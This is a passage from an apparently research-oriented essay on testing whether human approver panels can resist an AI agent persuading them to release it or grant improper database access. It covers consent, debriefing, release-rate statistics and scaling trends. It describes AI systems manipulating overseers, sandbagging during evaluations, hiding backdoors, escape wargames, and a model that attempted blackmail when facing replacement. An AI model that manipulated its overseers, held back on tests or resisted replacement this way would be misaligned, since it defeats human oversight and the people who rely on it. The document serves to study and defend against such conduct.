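The least deceptive method is to give participants a true but general notice. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, an early paper on the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, that participants got the "may or may not be helpful" notice along with details of the study's purpose, procedures and risks. At the end, the researchers revealed whether the partner had been a person or an AI and gave the answer to every question that had one. The researchers did not have to tell participants anything false, and Claude still misled many of them.

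In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones and colleagues used a consent form that said the study required some deception, without specifying what, and promised a full debriefing. This gives researchers more freedom, and the models persuaded many participants despite this warning. But in a release test, approvers who know only that something is false may decide that it is the £100 bonus, so the form would have to state which parts are true, starting with the pay.

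Under a third method, people agree in advance to be tested at unknown times. Airport screeners are already tested this way, with projected images of weapons. A company could ask its approvers to agree to receive a few planted requests over the next three months. By the second month they would be paying little attention to the warning, as they would in ordinary work, so this is probably the most realistic method that still involves consent. The software must intercept any approval of a planted request so that it has no effect. It should also reveal the test immediately after the decision, because an approver who mistook a real request for a test could do serious damage.

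Finally, an employer can run an exercise without asking each employee, as many companies do when they send their staff fake phishing emails. The psychologists' code allows research into job or organisational effectiveness without consent if it does not put participants' employability at risk. That is hard to guarantee when the results show which employees let the agent into the customer database. An outside researcher could keep the individual results and give managers only the totals, but staff would have to trust the researcher to do so.

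The main experiment could use the general notice and add that the agent may say untrue things. Advance consent suits a later test at a company that already has approvers.

Neither the quiz nor the study by Jones and colleagues had a group that received no warning, so neither shows how much a warning protects people. Specific warnings during a conversation can protect them, since the warden tested by Wachowiak and colleagues roughly halved the dishonest assistant's success. The notice should therefore appear once, before the first request, rather than beside every message.

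Athabasca University's *Principle E*, a teaching page on research ethics, recommends piloting a less deceptive version of a study to find out how much deception the study needs. A small pilot would be too imprecise here, because by the formula given earlier, detecting a fall from 40% to 29% takes about 290 decisions per wording. It would be more efficient to randomise two truthful wordings, one mild and one blunt, across every arm of the main experiment. If the blunt wording changed only the criterion, researchers could use it in future without much loss.

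### Whether a debriefing undoes the persuasion

Athabasca University's *Principle H* defines debriefing partly as a way to remove the harmful effects of deception, but debriefing does not always remove them. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones, and gave them random feedback on how well they had done. After learning that the feedback was random, people still rated their own ability partly in line with it. The effect largely disappeared when the experimenters also explained how such impressions can survive a correction.

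More recent conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues are encouraging, because a corrective conversation with a model reversed the beliefs that GPT-4o had created. A paragraph of text at the end of a session may be less effective.

Most false beliefs from a release test concern a fictional company, so it hardly matters if they linger, but two kinds could do harm. A database engineer might rely on an invented claim about permissions at work, and someone who approved five illegitimate requests might conclude that they are a poor judge of people or machines. The debriefing should therefore show which line of the ticket showed whether each request was legitimate, warn that any technical claim by the agent may be false, and explain that impressions can persist after a correction. Within a week, an engineer on the research team could check the transcripts and send each approver a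 list of the false technical claims they had heard.

### Harms particular to this test

Hurst names humiliation as a risk of the Reddit study, and it is more likely here because approvers learn that they made the wrong decision. Debriefings should be private, even for panels. It helps to tell people what share of approvers in the pilot granted the same request, and that the researchers chose the most persuasive model they could find.

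Mistakes also cost approvers money. If each approver sees ten illegitimate requests and loses £5 for every one they approve, an approver who happens to face a persuader that fools 60% of people would lose £10 more on average than one whose persuader fools 40%. The consent form should state that the bonus depends partly on chance, and the hourly wage should be fair without the bonus.

When panel members can talk to each other, a person who refuses alone may face pressure from two impatient strangers as well as the agent. Approvers can use pseudonyms, and each should have a button for leaving the discussion without telling the others why. The experimenter should never reveal final votes by name. If colleagues take part together and are asked to share their error rates, as suggested earlier, each needs a private way to decline, or the team will notice who objected.

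**Personal data.** The Zurich team profiled people from their old posts, which worried the canton's data protection commissioner. Wachowiak and colleagues used personality and knowledge questionnaires that participants completed after consenting. Tailoring to the answers produced no significant gain in any task. With tailoring, the dishonest assistant did about 20 points better in the business task, 19 points worse in the hiring task and no differently in the file task.

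Because there is so little evidence of a benefit, the persuader's file should hold only what the approver has provided during the study, such as their job and reasons for past decisions. Approvers should see the file at the debriefing. In the condition where the persuader gets a file on the wrong person, the file should describe an invented person, because otherwise the persuader might repeat one participant's details to another.

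Jones and colleagues released all their conversations in anonymised form, which is reasonable for arguments about physics puzzles. Conversations in which an AI talks its way past a safeguard are more sensitive, but keeping them entirely secret also has drawbacks, as the AI-box games showed.

Publishing the arguments alone may reveal little, since the model that produced them can produce more. Publishing them with their outcomes is more dangerous, because a thousand conversations labelled "released" or "refused" could train a model to pick the replies most likely to sway approvers, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for political arguments. The experimenter could publish every vote labelled with the tactics used, along with a few sample conversations without their outcomes, and give the data linking conversations to outcomes only to researchers who apply to check the results. The psychologists'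 code expects authors to share data for that purpose, provided they can protect participants' confidentiality.

### When someone wants their data removed

Withdrawal is more complicated for panels than for individuals. In König and colleagues' experiment, 54 of 828 people indicated at the end that the researchers should not use their data. If the same share of people withdrew independently from a release test, 13% of two-person panels and 18% of three-person panels would lose a member.

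People who feel ashamed may also be more likely to withdraw. Suppose the true rate of wrongful release is 40%, and 15% of those who released the agent withdraw, compared with 2% of the others. The measured rate would fall to 37%. To reduce this bias, the consent form could ask permission to keep an anonymous count of the panel's decisions even if a member later withdraws everything they wrote. If someone refuses, the experimenter can report how many decisions are missing from each arm and how the result would change if all the missing decisions had been releases.

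### When to stop

A conversation should stop if the approver asks, shows distress, or starts to describe a painful event from their own life. It should also stop if the persuader threatens the approver, claims that a person will die, or pretends to have suffered abuse. The persuader can argue about invoices without these tactics. The Zurich team reviewed messages manually but still let through one from an invented rape victim, so reviewers need a written list of forbidden content and the authority to end a session. A second model can check for the same things, with a person on duty to respond.

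The study as a whole also needs a threshold for pausing. Suppose the review board accepts that 2% of approvers may still feel upset the next day. The experimenter could pause recruitment if six or more of the first 100 report this. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of pausing unnecessarily would be less than 2%. If it were 10%, the chance of pausing would be 94%. A single case of serious harm should be enough to pause the study.

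### A sequence for the billing agent

1. **Invitation.** The advertisement describes a paid study about supervising an AI agent that may be unreliable. People get the full consent form at least a day before the session.

2. **Consent.** The form could read: "You will decide whether an AI agent at an invented company may resume work. It always wants you to agree. Some of its requests meet the company's rules and some do not. It may tell you things that are untrue and press you hard. What we tell you about your pay is true. We will explain which requests broke the rules when you have finished." Panel members also learn that the other approvers are real and will see what they write to them. In any arm with a human persuader, the form describes the persuader in every arm as a person or an AI.

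3. **A check.** Each person answers two questions, on whether the agent may lie and on how to leave without losing their hourly pay. More than half of König's readers failed to report a one-line note about who wrote their text, so a ticked box is poor evidence that someone has understood a form.

4. **Requests.** Approvers judge the requests. Anyone can pause or leave at any point.

5. **Questions before the explanation.** Approvers describe what they thought the study was about and whether they believed the scenario.

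6. **Private debriefing.** The experimenter goes through every request with the deciding line of the ticket, including those the approver judged correctly. The approver sees the persuader's instructions, any file it had on them, and any false statement it made about a colleague.

7. **Choices about data.** Approvers decide separately whether researchers may analyse their votes, read their messages, and publish extracts. Their pay does not depend on the answers.

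8. **Follow-up.** A message the next day asks how they feel and gives the name of someone to contact. The list of false technical claims follows within the week.

In the four-week study, steps 5 to 7 would come after a participant's last session, because explaining the study earlier would change their remaining decisions. Participants should not have to wait for everyone else to finish, even though some may tell later recruits what they have learned. The experimenter should check on participants after every session, since they are still affected by what the agent has told them.

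## What small tests imply for stronger systems

Suppose the company runs its experiment and no panel wrongly releases the billing agent. Within a year the company will probably have moved the agent to a newer model, and the result will be little evidence that panels can withstand that one. A wrongful release would be stronger evidence about later models, because if today's model can talk panels into one, a stronger model probably can too. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe the same asymmetry in tests of dangerous abilities generally. Such tests can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but they cannot set an upper limit or reliably forecast what later models will do.

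### If a panel releases the agent

There is some evidence that stronger models mislead people more. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result.

A larger model is not always more persuasive. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the newer version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, probably a much larger model, shifted them by 10.5. A newer model may also refuse to argue at all. It is therefore safer to predict what a stronger model could do with suitable training and instructions than how it will behave when the company first installs it.

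A sceptic may object that the panel failed because its members were careless, not because the scheme is unsound. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* faced a similar objection. When the researchers contacted their listeners again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They argue that inattentive answers would hardly have left any lasting change. That is reasonable, but since only about a seventh of the effect survived, it does not show that most listeners had thought hard.

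A release experiment can test for carelessness more directly. If approvers grant 30% of illegitimate requests when nobody argues for them and 40% when the model does, the model accounts for only ten percentage points. If nearly all the wrongful releases came from people who never opened the repair ticket, the company could put the ticket's deciding line on the approval screen and test again. But if approvers had read that line, voted to refuse and then changed their minds during the conversation, carelessness would be a poor explanation, and a more persuasive model would probably cause more wrongful releases.

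Real panels also include careless approvers. The person on night duty may be no more careful than a paid test volunteer, and a stronger model would persuade that person just as easily.

### If every panel refuses

Suppose 60 panels each judge one illegitimate request and all of them refuse. If the true rate of wrongful release were p, the chance of 60 refusals would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. The limit applies only to the persuader tested, with the same instructions, against similar approvers and requests.

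A 5% success rate is high for a system that can make repeated requests. If each of 100 requests had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that the agent would get out at least once would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

| Illegitimate requests, all refused | Upper 95% limit on wrongful releases | Chance of at least one release in 100 independent requests, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
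| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) discusses what evidence a company would need to argue that its model is incapable of manipulating staff. Its example threshold is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Meeting that threshold would take 4,603 trials per task without a success. With two-person panels and 20 minutes per request, each task would take about 3,100 hours of approvers' time.

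The limits in the table also assume independent trials. If 15 panels judged four illegitimate requests each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, their 60 refusals would provide about as much information as 38 independent ones, and the limit would rise to 8%. Using too few distinct requests would be a bigger problem. If one in ten of the stories the agent could tell would fool almost every panel, a test with three randomly chosen stories would miss all of these 73% of the time, and a test with 20 would miss them 12% of the time. A real agent would not choose its story at random.

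Repeated requests to the same panel are not independent, as in the earlier example of rotating gullible approvers, so an average success rate of 5% can be much less dangerous than it looks. If one panel in 20 believes whatever the agent says and the others never do, an agent that asks one panel 100 times has only a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. If panels differ less sharply, following the beta-binomial model with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the chance is about 50%. An agent that could approach 100 different panels would again have a 99% chance.

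These figures also leave out fatigue, rapport and learning, which a test with one request per panel cannot measure. Extrapolating the result to a year of requests would require evidence from repeated sessions.

The model may also have held back, which researchers call sandbagging. A model trying to get its operators to trust the panel would have a reason not to persuade the approvers. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest varying the signs that someone is watching, to see whether the model does better when it seems unobserved. Another check is to add random noise to the model's parameters. A model that lacks an ability should gradually get worse, while one that is hiding it may improve at first. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that these methods can't yet give complete assurance. The noise test also needs many runs, so an experimenter would probably have to use simulated approvers.

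### Comparing models of rising strength

Researchers can test several models and fit a trend to predict how stronger ones will perform. Suppose three successive models get lone approvers to grant 10%, 16% and 24% of illegitimate requests, with 150 decisions per model. A straight line through the log odds predicts 35% for the next model and 47% for the one after that. But the 95% range for the 47% prediction is about 26% to 70%, even if the true trend is a straight line.

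Lone approvers are better than panels for measuring a trend across models. If 60 panels refuse every request from all three models, there is no trend to fit, even though true approval rates of 0.1%, 1% and 3% could easily produce that result. An experimenter could measure the trend with lone approvers and test panels only against the weakest and strongest models.

It is less clear how to measure a model's strength. Hackenburg and colleagues used the computing power that went into its initial training. On their trend line, a model with 100 times as much as the best models of early 2025 would shift opinions by 13.8 points instead of 10.6. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with 1.8 points more persuasion among models that the researchers had adapted for conversation in the same way, but only 0.3 points more (95% range −1.2 to 1.9) among models that companies had finished by their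 own methods. Computing power therefore helps little in predicting which commercial model will be the most persuasive.

General ability may not predict persuasiveness much better. Grok 4, the least persuasive model in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on a difficult academic exam, according to its developer. All these persuasion figures also describe political opinions, and nobody has measured how many wrongful releases correspond to a one-point shift in opinion.

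In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) fitted trends to the results of games in which one language model tries to get past another. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is good enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as the game allows. Skill at a simple counting game followed this pattern. In the four games meant to resemble oversight, the results depended heavily on the game.

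| Game | What the attacker does | Do generally stronger attackers do better? | Do generally stronger overseers do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers who vote on whom to eliminate | Yes | Yes, by more |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer before a judge | No | Yes |
| Backdoor code | Hides a malicious flaw in a program | Yes, by a lot | Slightly |
| Wargames | Plays a confined AI trying to escape | Hardly | Yes |

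The wargame looks most like a release request, but another model narrated what happened, so the attacker never had to persuade a person. Human approvers can't be expected to match the gains in the last column, because the overseers improved by being newer models too, while the people on a panel stay much the same from one generation of AI to the next.

The games also show that stronger models can score higher without being better at the skill a game is meant to test. Stronger models did better at the backdoor game because more of their backdoors worked. When Engels and colleagues looked only at working backdoors, stronger models were no better at hiding them. Similarly, a newer persuader might win more releases because it refuses or concedes less often, rather than because its arguments are better. That improvement would stop once the model never refused or conceded.

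### Widening the gap on purpose

An experimenter can also imitate a stronger persuader by giving today's model unfair advantages. The model could have an hour with each approver instead of ten minutes, a file on their past decisions, and advice from a database engineer. It could also rehearse against simulated approvers and send the best of a dozen drafts. If panels still refuse, the company has some margin for improvements in the model. Dassanayake and colleagues recommend such a buffer because a company may give its model new tools or further training after the test. However, the extra time may only bore the approver, and a more capable model might succeed with one sentence that today's model would never think of.

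Testers can also widen the gap in knowledge between the model and the approvers by choosing approvers who know less. Database engineers, customer service staff and people who have never seen a repair ticket could all judge the same requests. If wrongful releases rose steeply as the approvers' knowledge fell, the company should worry about a model that knows more than its engineers do. But novices are an imperfect substitute for engineers facing a stronger model. A novice may miss a fact that any engineer would notice, while a very capable model would have to fool engineers who had noticed it.

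Ajeya Cotra proposed a more systematic version in 2021, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then judge how well they did. For release requests, the experts would be engineers who can tell from the complete file whether the agent may resume, and the participants would be approvers who cannot.

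Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a first, simplified version at Anthropic. Participants answered 100 exam questions, many on specialised subjects, or 100 questions about short stories that they had too little time to read. They could consult an unreliable AI assistant, and the researchers used existing answer keys instead of experts. With the assistant's help, participants scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. Only five people worked on each task, and the researchers excluded one from each group who had scored too well unaided to leave a gap to study.

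*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggests a less encouraging explanation. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they asked the assistant nothing. They may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and trusted the assistant when they didn't. That strategy would do better than either the person or the assistant working alone, without anyone catching the assistant in a mistake. The pattern did not appear in the questions about stories, which people could not have answered from their own knowledge.

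Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers judge 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Their final judgments were 74% accurate, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer. After their research they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

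An approver who searches the logs and finds nothing against the agent's story could make the same mistake. Requiring positive evidence, such as the name of the system on the ticket, would be safer. Recchia and colleagues also found in an earlier experiment that showing people AI-written arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, though not overall.

Deference can also cancel the benefit of a panel. Suppose each of three approvers can judge 70% of illegitimate requests for themselves and trusts the agent on the rest, wrongly approving 30%. If all three lack the same knowledge, a panel that requires unanimous approval also wrongly approves 30%. If a later model's work is so technical that they can judge only 20% of its illegitimate requests, the panel's rate of wrongful approval rises to 80%, even if the new model is no more eloquent than the old one.

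### Would superhuman persuasion be different in kind?

In nearly every experiment, the persuader can only talk, and only for a few short sessions. Dassanayake and colleagues describe attacks that take much longer. An AI system that does useful safety research for months could use its good record to ask for more access. It could learn what each employee cares about and build up a group of supporters who sincerely believe they are making the company safer. It could also offer rewards or make threats. In simulated scenarios where Claude Opus 4 faced replacement, it attempted blackmail 84% of the time.

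The billing agent might even try to change the rules. Over several months, it could convince the company that every repair ticket should list the customer database by default. Approvers would then check the ticket and correctly approve the request, and an experiment that scored them against the written rules would record no wrongful release. Dassanayake and colleagues add that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, so a trend fitted to earlier models would not predict them.

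One argument for the opposing case is that persuasive skill seems to make little difference. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by only 3.6 points more than random online workers. None of the 275 human persuaders in its first two studies was reliably better than the AI. Models are therefore already superhuman at this task, yet they shift opinions by about 14 points out of 100, far too little to make anyone believe anything.

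Stronger models may not be able to extend the AI's lead much by saying more. That lead seemed to come from the number of claims the AI made, but six of its replies already take seven or eight minutes to read at an ordinary speed, which is about half the time a typical conversation lasts. A later model could choose its claims better, but people could not read many more of them in the same time. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories that hard psychological limits restrict how far anyone can be persuaded.

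An approver can refuse a request without winning the argument, as AI-box gatekeepers could by repeating "no". An approver can also check the request against a repair ticket, which lists the same systems however good the agent's story is. But refusing everything blocks useful work, and that loss grows as the agent's work becomes more valuable. Checking works only when people know how to check, and most of the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment did not. Persuasion fades over months, but this helps little because one moment of agreement is enough for a release.

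Both sides could accept that the danger depends on whether people can still check the fact that settles the decision, and whether the system can influence the records and rules they check it against. A panel that only has to find a name on a ticket should resist persuasion much longer than one that has to decide whether an AI's research plan is safe.

People who expect stronger systems to differ in kind from those tested should become less worried if, over several generations, models trained to persuade and given extra time won more releases from approvers who had no ticket to check, but not from those who had one. That would show that the models were getting more persuasive and the ticket was still protecting the panel. A flat trend in both cases would be less reassuring, because the models might be holding back.

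Those who trust human resistance to persuasion should worry more if approvers correctly named the deciding line, voted to refuse, and then let the agent out anyway, especially if they were engineers with money at stake who had promised to follow the ticket. They should also change their minds if there were a sudden jump between two successive models, far above the fitted trend, or if a model in a longer simulation got employees to rewrite the rule.

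### Reporting a result and when it expires

Findings about AI persuasion have gone out of date quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Six months later, in the contest with elite debaters, the AI was clearly more persuasive in text conversations. Chen and colleagues describe a similar change. Earlier research with Claude 3.5 had found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and campaign advertisements, but in August 2025 newer models raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a short video of a human advocate.

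A report on a panel experiment should describe exactly what the panel resisted and when the result stops applying. In this invented example, 60 panels each judged one illegitimate and one legitimate request.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Persuader | Exact model release and instructions; free to lie; no files on approvers; argued for release in 98% of conversations |
| Date | January to February 2027 |
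| Time allowed | Ten minutes with each approver, in one session |
| Panel | Two online workers with database experience; unanimity rule; private conversations with the agent, then five minutes' discussion |
| Stakes | £100 bonus, with £5 lost for each wrong vote of either kind |
| Requests | 20 matched pairs |
| Result | 0 of 60 illegitimate requests granted (upper 95% limit 4.9%); 45 of 60 legitimate requests granted |
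| Expiry | After six months, or sooner if the model, its access to approvers, the panel or the rules change |

The fixed date matters because a developer can change a model without changing its name, as happened with the two versions of GPT-4o. A model's access changes when, for example, it gains memory of past conversations, new tools, or more time with approvers.

The company could also retest lone approvers whenever a new model comes out, which is cheaper than assembling panels. If the old model fooled them 40% of the time, detecting a rise to 50% would take about 385 decisions with each model. Such a rise would be a good reason to repeat the panel experiment early. If a panel wrongly released the agent, that result should stand until the company has changed the panel or its procedures and the new arrangement has passed a test, even if the model that fooled the original panel is no longer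 in use.
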